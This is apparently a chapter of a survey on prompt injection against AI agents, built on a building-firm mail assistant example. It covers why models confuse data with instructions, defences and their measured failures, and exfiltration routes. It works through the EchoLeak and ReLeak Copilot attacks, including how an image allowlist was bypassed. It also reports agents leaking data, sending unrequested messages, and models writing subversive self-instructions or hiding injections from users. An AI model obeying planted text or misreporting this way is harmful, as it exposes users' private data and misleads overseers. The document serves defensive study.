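Suppose a site supervisor at the building firm cannot open the folder of bids but can edit the shared delivery schedule. He adds text to the schedule that leads the manager's assistant to email him a bid. This is indirect injection because he is a third party to her conversation with the assistant, even though he has a login at the firm. The firm can discipline him, as it could the bricklayer, if the schedule records who edited it. But he also knows what the manager asks for every morning and what the files are called, which helps him write the injected text.

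If he plants no instructions and just emails the manager to ask for the bids, the assistant may still send them, because she has told it to deal with her mail. This leak resembles the one in which the bricklayer simply asked what the foreman earned. It isn't an injection under the definition in *Agent-Sentry*, because the request is ordinary for an email and he addressed it to her, so a detector for planted instructions would find none.

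Li and colleagues found a related ambiguity in AgentDojo, an older test for agents. AgentDojo placed an attack in the main text of a website belonging to a harmless user called Dora. A defence had no basis for distinguishing an instruction Dora wanted there from one somebody else had added. In their own tests, Li and colleagues put web page attacks only in advertising banners, where an outsider could plausibly buy space.

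Text that an agent reads can act as a prompt injection even when there is no attacker. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a chatbot that answered questions using passages retrieved from the documentation for Willison's own software, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. The closest match in the documentation was a passage from the release notes with an example in which a user asks a model to play a gerbil. OpenAI has reported another variant, which Willison noted in 2026, in which models in training wrote subversive instructions to themselves into the summaries that agents make when their context fills up.

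A threat model built around an attacker's goals and access leaves out these accidental cases, which have no attacker. The gerbil did no harm, but an agent with tools might mistake an example command in a manual for an order and delete real files. Checking who wrote the manual would not help, because its author is honest and the example is correct. Requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything would work as well here as it does against an attacker.

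## Why models confuse data with instructions, and whether this can be fixed

The chatbot that answered as a gerbil and the assistant that emailed a bid to a stranger both followed text that they should only have read. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers will ever rule out this mistake. One of its technical directors explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025).

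David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which works because a database treats data as instructions. Engineers stopped SQL injection by making the database keep the two apart. A language model has no such separation, because it handles both as tokens (words and pieces of words) and only ever predicts the next token. The usual defences try to add the separation to a technology that lacks it. David C, describing current models, therefore sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be eliminated as completely as SQL injection can be.

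### How databases solved the problem

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose the lamp shop's staff look up orders by typing a customer's surname, and a carelessly written program pastes the surname into a command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This works for Smith, but for a customer called O'Brien the command ends in `surname = 'O'Brien'`. The apostrophe in the name closes the quotation early, so the database reads the surname as O, tries to read the rest as part of the command, and returns an error. The error shows that text entered as a name can change the command, and an attacker would choose text that changes it to their advantage.

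A parameterised query sends the command and the name separately. The command is now

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

and the database works out what it means before it looks at any name. It then compares O'Brien with the surnames on file. Nothing the customer types can become a command, because the database has finished reading commands by then. The programmer doesn't have to guess what an attack might look like.

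Buffer overflows, which David C also mentions, had no such neat solution. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data overruns the memory set aside for it, and the computer may run it as code. Pant, Lohani and Kumar point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) that engineers needed roughly three decades to contain the problem. The engineers used several layers of protection, including processors that refuse to run code from memory meant for data, and programming languages that prevent the error. Prompt injection could also become much rarer, even if it has no equivalent of the parameterised query.

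### The confused deputy

David C suggests that designers stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records. CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the problem as CWE-441.

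When a customer talks the lamp shop's agent into a $400 refund, the agent has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, because it pays with the shop's key. The compiler is easier to fix because it can identify which file name came from the user, so it could open that file with the user's rights instead of its own. The mail assistant processes the manager's request and ten strangers' emails before it writes a tool call, and it has no reliable record of whose behalf the call is on. This is why David C calls the model inherently confusable and recommends limiting what it can do, mostly with controls outside the model.

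### What a model can tell about its sources

An ordinary model does receive its input only as tokens. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each token has one embedding, so the word "send" enters the model as the same numbers whether the manager or a stranger wrote it. The model has to learn from training what the operator's labels on the different parts of the context imply.

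Models learn something about who wrote what. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They put the same passages of web text inside different labels, so a probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With correct labels, the probe for reasoning gave the model's own reasoning an average score of 85%, and the user's and the assistant's words 5% or less.

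When Ye and colleagues removed the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's, it scored 85%. How the text sounded outweighed its label, and tests on other models suggested the same. The confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

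A model does make some distinction between data and instructions, but it relies partly on clues that an attacker can imitate, whereas a parameterised query relies on something the attacker can't alter.

### Ranking, marking and screening

David C names three ways developers try to make models distinguish instructions from data more reliably: training them to put instructions before data, marking the data, and screening it for attacks.

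Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, tool. (OpenAI keeps the system message for itself, so the operator's standing instructions count as the developer's.) Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy source $i$, counting from the most trusted. Then

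$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the operator says to answer only yes or no and the user asks for a poem, no response satisfies both, so the user doesn't get a poem.

An assistant that followed the rule literally would act on the fake homeowner's request for a bid, because it can do so and still write the summary the manager asked for, so the two requests don't conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool results. The model must then either judge which instructions are malicious or ignore every instruction in a tool result, including the ones it needs.

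Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the ranking. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tried them on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revised them. A short program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks penalised refusals, because otherwise the model could have scored well by refusing anything that mentioned a password. Average obedience across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed nearly one time in eight. The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat answers.

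A simpler approach is to mark outside text. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2024, adds special markers to the context so that the model can tell the task from outside text. Markers are easy to add, but the probe results suggest why a model may ignore them. StruQ, from the same year, and its successor SecAlign also retrain the model. SecAlign uses pairs of responses, one that follows the user and one that follows an injected instruction, and trains the model to prefer the first.

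Screening usually means putting a small, separate model, trained on known attacks and harmless text, in front of the agent. MELON (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a bland request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the outside text, not the user.

Screening is hardest when an email contains a lie instead of an obvious command. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) made 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant had authority to act, for example under company policy, and the other made a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors were given only the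 email, which couldn't show what the user had authorised. Their scores on this test don't show that they miss ordinary injections. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same difficulty, saying that screening for well-developed attacks becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including examples of marking, training and screening. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

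Training a model to ignore injections can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave a model an email tool and had the user ask only for a summary. Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B sent an unrequested reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, while the version with SecAlign training replied to 88%. In another test, neither version obeyed the planted instructions, but the ordinary model reported 90% of them to the user and the SecAlign version only 55%, which suggests that the training may also make a model less likely to mention injections.

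### Building the separation into the model

The agent's software tracks which text came from a tool, but an ordinary model receives this information only as text labels. Some researchers instead build the information into the model's calculations, where nothing written in an email can change it.

Zverev and colleagues do this with the embeddings. They split the numbers in each embedding into pairs and rotate each pair by 90 degrees if the token is data:

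$$(x, y) \rightarrow (-y, x)$$

"Send" in the manager's request keeps its usual embedding, and "send" in an email gets the rotated one. This lowered the average success rate of one set of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of another from 45% to 36%, without any training on attacks. These tests used single exchanges. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b and gave the model tools. It completed only 10% of the tasks in one test of agents and almost none in three others. Three of ASIDE's designers also worked on *Heads of Security*, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the poor results.

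Shilov and colleagues put the separation in the model's attention heads instead. A model has many of these, and each one decides how much weight to give every earlier token. If a head would give token $j$ the weight $w_j$, *Heads of Security* multiplies it by a gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the token is trusted, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{g_j w_j}{\sum_k g_k w_k}$$

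Suppose an attention head splits all its weight equally between the manager's request and the paragraph planted in an email. A gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the planted paragraph raises the request's share from 50% to about 91%. Each head learns its own gates, so heads that matter for following instructions can give the email little weight while others still attend to it.

To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained attacking models by rewarding them for successful injections. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. But an attacker who had the model's parameters and optimised the text directly could still reach 50% on gpt-oss-20b. This took about three times as much computing as attacking the undefended model, a modest obstacle for a determined attacker. The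 gates reduce the influence of untrusted text but can hardly remove it, since the model has to read an email to summarise it.

The gates also lowered Llama's completion rate without any attack from 33.7% to 18.3% on AgentDyn, the test in which agents must follow some instructions in third-party text. Shilov and colleagues say that separation is not a complete defence. Separation suits text that is only data, and someone still has to decide which text that is.

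Russinovich changes the model's internal state instead of its attention. *CounterSteer* finds a direction in that state associated with following a planted instruction, then subtracts it at every token in a tool result. Across five models with public weights, attack success rates fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The method largely stopped tool hijacking but was weaker against parameter manipulation, such as a changed account number. In those cases, Russinovich could detect the model's choice only as it wrote the argument, not while it was reading the text.

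### Would separation be enough?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating instructions from data a key research problem, "if attainable", but warns that even if this were solved, false data could still corrupt an agent's tool calls. For example, an invoice with the wrong account number could lead an agent to pay the wrong account, even if the invoice contained no instructions.

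Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a more general argument. Suppose the manager tells her assistant to pay for a skip once the director has approved it, and an email arrives saying that the director has. This is a claim, not a command, and the assistant is supposed to act on it if it is true. If the assistant can't check, an honest email and a forged one look the same, so it must pay with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It wrongly withholds an approved payment with probability $1-q$ and wrongly pays a fraudster with probability $q$. The two error rates always add up to one:

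$$(1-q) + q = 1$$

Making the agent more cautious only exchanges one error for the other. To avoid both, it has to check, either by asking the director or by looking for the approval in a system that strangers can't write to. A human bookkeeper who couldn't phone the director would have the same problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always remain, because this depends on what the agent can verify. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That forecast is plausible, but the "always" in their title depends on it.

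Some of the failures they found were just poor judgement. In each of 100 test cases, a colleague's email asked for a task the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user hadn't authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

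### Never perfect, never good enough, not fixed yet

People who say prompt injection can't be solved may mean that no defence will ever be perfect, that none will ever be good enough to rely on, or only that nobody has solved it yet.

The case for "never perfect" is strong for models of the usual design. Pant and colleagues offer a proof. Suppose someone sees a token's representation inside the model and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

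$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of representation are. It is 0 if they are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. Embeddings in an ordinary model do overlap, since operators and strangers use many of the same words, so the error can't be zero. For the model's later internal states, which also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and don't prove one. They also exclude models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems where outside software authorises the tool calls.

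The result gives little information about how often attacks succeed. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.98, the error would be 1%, and with a TV of 0.999998, it would be one in a million. Both are imperfect, but the difference would matter a great deal to an operator.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likewise says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that developers can keep reducing the risk. In March 2026 OpenAI added that it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though using one may not always be feasible or affordable. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if people believe this prediction. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the paper doesn't commit their employers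 to a position.

What counts as good enough depends on what the agent can do, so none of this evidence establishes "never good enough". If an agent receives 1,000 planted messages a year and one in 10,000 works, an attack succeeds once every ten years on average. The lamp shop could accept that if its software capped refunds at $50, but the building firm might not if its agent could send out the payroll. An attacker would also put more effort into the payroll, so the success rate might rise above one in 10,000. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

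The easiest claim to support is that models' confusion of data with instructions has not been fixed yet. The gates in *Heads of Security* date from October 2026, and an attacker with enough computing power can still get past them.

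## Data exfiltration: how private data leaves through an agent

An attacker whose prompt injection gets past the model still needs the agent to take a useful action. Often that action is exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere the attacker can read it. The fake homeowner did this by getting the mail assistant to email out a bid. The theft was complete when the email arrived, regardless of what the assistant told the manager afterwards.

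### Two leaks that work differently

An agent can reveal other people's private data to its own user. For example, a firm's payroll agent might tell a bricklayer what the foreman earns. A monitor on the firm's outgoing traffic would not detect this leak, because the salary appears only in a reply to a logged-in employee.

A model may also memorise private text during training and later repeat it to someone who prompts it in the right way. That text is in the model's parameters, so the manager can't protect it by changing what her assistant can open or where it can send mail. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on privacy in language models has dealt with memorised data and with leaks in the text a model produces. Researchers can detect such leaks by reading the model's output, but that isn't enough with an agent, which can send data out in a tool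 call while its reply looks normal.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data by planting text only if the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content that can redirect it, and has a way to send data out. In June 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination and warned that an attacker can easily trick any agent with all three into handing over data.

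Willison listed 17 products and features where such leaks had been found since April 2023, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a vendor can't do this for people who combine tools from several suppliers, and Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. Willison thinks the only safe course for those people is to avoid the combination altogether.

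The mail assistant meets all three conditions. Counting its tools would not reveal this, because one tool can supply more than one condition. The inbox contains the manager's private correspondence and text from strangers. The tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted content and also sends a request to somebody else's server. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which supplied all three conditions by itself. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed code changes.

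### Taking one condition away

If the operator removes access to the inbox and the files, the assistant can still fetch web pages and send mail. It could, for example, compare timber prices and email the results to a colleague. A malicious page could no longer reach the stored bids, but it could have the assistant report a false price or send the bookkeeper a payment request under the manager's name. Some private data would remain, because the manager's request is in the context. If she mentions that the firm is bidding £240,000 for a school roof, the page could have the assistant send that figure to an attacker.

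Removing the untrusted content is harder, because the assistant would have to give up incoming mail, the web and every file that began as an attachment, which account for most of its usefulness. It could still look up the firm's own schedule and write to the foreman. Strangers could no longer put text in front of the model, but the site supervisor still could by editing the delivery schedule. The assistant could also leak data without any attacker, for instance by picking the wrong Dave from the address list and sending him a file.

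To remove the way out, the operator would have to take away the mail-sending and page-fetching tools and display replies as plain text, so that nothing in them can load from outside. The assistant could still read, search and answer. A planted paragraph might still lead it to open the payroll, but the result would go only to the manager. The paragraph could also cause harm that doesn't depend on leaking data. It might lead the assistant to tell the manager that the timber is coming on Thursday when it isn't, or to leave a customer's complaint out of the summary. If the assistant had a tool for deleting files, an attacker could destroy the bids without receiving any of them.

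These examples suggest that the trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent that lacks one of the conditions is much harder to steal data from, but it may still give its user false information or act against her interests.

### The ways out

Egress is any route by which data can leave the agent's environment. The routes fall into five classes.

| Class of egress | What carries the data | Does the user have to do anything? |
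|---|---|---|
| Outbound requests | A tool that contacts an outside server, for example to fetch a page or run code | No |
| Links and images | The program that displays the agent's reply or file | Only for links that need a click |
| Messages | Email, chat or any other message the agent sends | No, unless the operator requires approval |
| Shared or public places | A file, comment or code change that the attacker can open | No |
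| Persuasion | The user, who discloses something when the agent asks | Yes |

Requests, links and images can carry data out because a web address can contain data, and the server receives the address with each request. An agent that can read any page on the web can therefore also send short messages to anyone who runs a website. Designers can easily miss this if they think of fetching pages as read-only. Willison calls the ways a tool could pass data out "almost limitless".

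Messages are the most obvious route, and they leave a copy in the manager's sent folder. Copying data to a shared location helps only an attacker who can open it. If the assistant copies a bid into the firm's delivery schedule, for example, the site supervisor can read it but a stranger can't.

Persuasion is different because the user can disclose something the agent never had. Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat make small talk to get its user's name, which it didn't have. A password that only the manager knows could leak the same way. Removing the agent's access to private data wouldn't prevent this, but a user who knew that the assistant never needs her password would be harder to fool.

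### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the case from public reports in *EchoLeak* but did not reproduce the attack.

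The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and no way to put questions to its Copilot. They only had to send an ordinary-looking email that would get through the spam filter to an employee who used Copilot. The employee later had to make a request that led Copilot to retrieve the email, such as asking for a summary of recent messages.

People call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The term can be misleading, though, because someone who never used Copilot was not at risk.

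Copilot could read the employee's emails and any file the employee could open, so an attacker could potentially reach all of these. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers as examples.

Copilot could not send email on its own. The data left when the employee's software automatically loaded an image in Copilot's reply. The attack got past all three of Microsoft's defences: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from replies, and a list of approved sites from which the software could load images. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would forward a request to an outside server.

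Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores reflect a remote attack that needs no privileges or user action and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity.

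Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. It published an advisory on June 11, the day Aim Security went public. According to the copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft had fully mitigated the vulnerability, customers didn't need to do anything, and nobody had exploited it. Microsoft runs the service, so it was better placed than its customers to notice an attack.

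EchoLeak shows that a stranger could have taken data from a widely used product with one email, despite three separate defences. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a production system, though that is too strong if only researchers ever used it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considered it an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

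### More leaks from Copilot

On December 3, 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that each attack began with an unread email but sent data out by a different route. The first again used an image in a reply. The second used a document that Copilot had saved with a link, which Microsoft's background software later followed. The third used code that Copilot ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no outside connection.

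The saved document is the hardest of these for a watchful user to catch, because the data can leave after they have read the whole conversation and closed the window. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests, the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, and nobody had to open the document.

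Microsoft fixed the three vulnerabilities between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no attacks that used them. Faisal attributes the series to Copilot's growing set of abilities, such as writing files and running code, each of which gives data another way to leave. If so, closing routes one at a time will protect users only until the next feature arrives. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a separate flaw from June.

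In August 2026, other researchers disclosed flaws in xAI's assistant Grok and again in Copilot. Grok was still leaking user data about two months after a warning in June, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). Microsoft has since patched the Copilot flaws, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

### Testing where to stop the data

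Microsoft's defences against EchoLeak included a check on what the model reads and limits on where its output can send data. Lan and colleagues at eBay compared these two kinds of control in an experiment published in February 2026.

The researchers built a small agent that could make web requests and ran it on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model with public weights. When the user mentioned a web address, the agent's software fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context. The user asked only for a summary, but the page contained an instruction to send a secret from the context to a server the researchers controlled. They counted a run as egress if any request reached that server, so they didn't have to judge from the agent's reply whether the attack had worked.

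The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack, 30 times each. The versions differed in where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the address redirected to another one, and which of two forms the attack took. Requests reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), compared with none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. The simple form of the attack worked in 99% of its runs. The more complicated form, meant to evade filters that examine one request at a time, worked in 77%.

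In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked harmless, so an operator who checked only the replies would have missed those attacks.

Lan and colleagues then added defences, one or two at a time, to a version of the attack that had always worked. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the agent tries to contact the attacker's server, and $b$ the share of those attempts that software outside the model blocks. The share of runs with egress is then

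$$P = a(1-b)$$

A warning to the model can only reduce $a$. A control on the network can increase $b$, even if the model is completely fooled.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt ($a$) | Attempts blocked ($b$) | Runs with egress ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Markers around outside text | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Warning and markers | 56.7% | 0% | 56.7% |
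| List of permitted domains | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 100% | 0% |

The markers had no effect by themselves. Adding them to the warning seemed to help a little, but the difference between 66.7% and 56.7% is three runs out of 30 and could easily be chance. The gap between warnings and network controls is far too large to be chance.

The list of permitted domains was bound to succeed in this test because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose a server that was not on it. The result confirms that the control works when the attacker's server is off the list. The 100% figure next to it is more informative. The model tried to send the secret in every run, and the list still blocked it.

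Two other filters inspected the content of each request, and no data got past them either. These results are hard to interpret because the agent attempted a request in only 23.3% of runs with one filter and in none with the other, even though neither filter acts until the model has written a request. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious-looking requests when such a filter is on, but it is unclear how the model could detect the filter.

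The 88.1% figure is a poor guide to the agents people now use. The model was small, its system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls, and the secret was already in the context, so the agent didn't have to search for it. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They did not test this, and OpenAI has successfully trained GPT-5 Mini to rank its instructions, which suggests that stronger models need not be more vulnerable.

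The ranking of the defences should hold up better than the percentages, because a network block doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It does depend on its list of allowed sites, and Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to route data through a compromised legitimate site or a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak had already got past Microsoft's list in a similar way.

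### Are the three conditions too coarse?

Useful agents often need all three parts of the trifecta. To handle the manager's request about the timber delivery, the agent had to read untrusted content in the supplier's email and on the council's page, get the foreman's address from her private files, and send an email. If she had to avoid that combination, she would have to do the job herself.

The conditions are also yes-or-no, so they ignore large differences in degree. An assistant that can email only the foreman and one that can email anybody both count as able to communicate externally. A planted paragraph might make the first assistant send the foreman a strange message, but a stranger would learn nothing unless they could read his mail.

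Willison's wording partly allows for this. His third condition is the ability to communicate "in a way that could be used to steal your data", which arguably excludes an assistant that writes only to the foreman. The complaint applies more to people who use the trifecta as a checklist and stop after asking whether the agent can send anything. It is more useful to ask which data the agent can reach during this job, who could have written what it reads, and who can read what it sends. Limits on destinations and Meta's "Rule of Two" turn questions like these into design rules.

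For the timber job, the assistant can work with narrow access. It needs the foreman's address but none of the bids. It has to read mail from one supplier and a page on one website, and to write to one colleague. Software could enforce these limits, but someone would have to work them out for each job, and some requests can't be limited this way. If the manager asks the assistant to deal with her mail, it may need any of her files and may have to write to anyone, so the coarse test's warning is correct.

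An assistant can also keep all three abilities but not use them together. Reddy and Gujral propose that it answer each question from either internal or external sources, using internal ones unless the user asks otherwise. They argue that this design would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would never have used a stranger's email to answer a question about internal projects. They did not test the proposal, and it would prevent the mail assistant from comparing the supplier's email with the firm's own schedule.

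Willison also cites a rule from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Under that rule, the assistant could search and send freely until it opened the supplier's email. After that, it would need the manager's approval to write to the foreman.

Lan and colleagues object that requiring approval for every network request would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and that users usually can't tell a legitimate request from a malicious one. The objection is convincing for web requests, where the manager would see a long address and have to guess its purpose. It is weaker for email, because a two-line message to the foreman about Thursday's timber takes a few seconds to check, and the manager would notice if it had a bid attached.

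## Unauthorised tool use: actions the user did not ask for

The manager can check a two-line message to the foreman because she knows what she asked for. For software to check it, someone has to turn her request into rules it can apply, and a short request leaves most of those rules unstated.

### What the user asked for and would accept

An action is unauthorised if the user neither asked for it nor would accept it as part of doing what she asked. The manager never told the assistant to look up the foreman's address, but the lookup was authorised because she would have been annoyed if it had stopped to ask. Including the payroll in the message would be unauthorised, even though she never told the assistant to leave it out. When the attacker is the user, as at the lamp shop, the operator's wishes decide instead.

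A file permission is much simpler than authorisation because it specifies only a person, a file and an operation. The operating system can check it before anything happens, regardless of why the person wants the file. The assistant always has permission to open the payroll file, but whether it is authorised to do so at a given moment depends on what the manager has just typed.

In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) try to turn each request into something like a list of permissions. A separate model receives only the request and the tool descriptions, never any outside text, and predicts which tools the task will require and with what arguments. Software then compares every call the agent makes with these predicted calls.

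When the software required an exact match, it raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one part of the test and 38% in the other. A difference as small as "last_week" versus "lastweek" could trigger one. Gong and Deng added a second model to judge whether a mismatch in the arguments mattered, and the false alarms fell to 1% and 3.3%, so the list was usable only when a model again interpreted what the user meant.

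A plan made in advance also can't account for what the assistant learns during the job. Nobody knew about the road closure until the assistant opened the supplier's email, so $S$ would probably not have contained a call to fetch the council's page, and the software would have blocked the call.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what caused a call. Its software reruns each step with a version of the outside text that keeps the information but weakens anything that works as an instruction. If the agent no longer makes the call, the text probably caused it, rather than the user's request. In one example, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's content may determine which of them gets the email, but it should not add Carol as a recipient. By the same reasoning, the supplier's email may lead the assistant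 to the council's page but not to the payroll. Like *CounterSteer*, the method doesn't cover delegated requests such as the to-do list.

### Three kinds of unauthorised call

In a **tool hijack**, the attacker chooses the call, typically to a tool that is not in $S$. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a task that doesn't require sending email, and a planted paragraph leads the assistant to email the bookkeeper in the manager's name, asking for a quick payment to a new supplier.

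In **parameter manipulation**, the tool is in $S$ but the attacker has changed its arguments. For example, the manager asks the assistant to email the foreman the delivery time. The assistant sends the single email she wanted, but planted text leads it to add an outside address to the CC line.

Russinovich also tracks **contamination**, in which injected text ends up in a legitimate tool call that the attacker wasn't targeting. Suppose the planted paragraph asks for the firm's bids and the assistant doesn't send them. The manager then asks it to email the director a summary of the morning's mail, and the summary reports as fact that all bids must now go to an outside auditor. Russinovich doesn't count this as a successful attack, because the attacker's objective failed. That is reasonable when scoring a defence, but the director may still believe the summary, or may have an assistant that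 reads it too.

Other researchers classify these attacks slightly differently. Gong and Deng call the first two kinds function hijacking and argument hijacking. He et al. distinguish attacks only by whether the attacker's task needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. Suppose the assistant sends the foreman his message and then sends a separate email to a stranger. The second email is a new action, but it needs no new tool, so He et al. would group it with changed arguments. Their grouping is more useful to a defender.

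### Attacks that need no extra tool

If the user asks only for a summary, the operator's software can switch off the sending tool before the assistant reads any mail. The email to the bookkeeper then can't go out, even if the model follows the planted paragraph. But the sending tool has to stay on if the user asks the assistant to write to the foreman, and switching off other tools won't stop an attack that uses only the sending tool.

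Software then has to check the arguments, and it can check some far better than others. The manager said "the foreman", so software can compare the recipients with the address list and catch the extra one. She didn't dictate the message, so there is nothing to compare it with. If the planted text makes the assistant tell him Friday instead of Thursday, the tool, the recipient and the format are all still correct. Invoice payments are even harder to check, because a manager who asks the assistant to pay an invoice may expect it to take the account number from the invoice itself.

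*CounterSteer*, the defence that alters a model's internal state, was also weaker here, resisting only 13 of 18 attempts at parameter manipulation. In Russinovich's tests, only retraining the model with SecAlign removed the problem. Eighteen attempts are too few to establish an exact rate, but the weakness is expected.

### What can be undone

Gong and Deng limit their defence to unauthorised actions because these carry a much higher risk of irreversible damage than wrong text does. This is broadly right, though the risk varies greatly from one action to another.

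| Consequence | Example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summary | The manager reads that the timber is coming when it isn't | A correction, if it reaches her before she acts |
| Changed file | The delivery schedule shows the wrong day | An earlier version of the file |
| Message | The bookkeeper gets a payment request in her name | A second message, though the bookkeeper may already have paid |
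| Deletion | The folder of bids is gone | A backup, if there is one |
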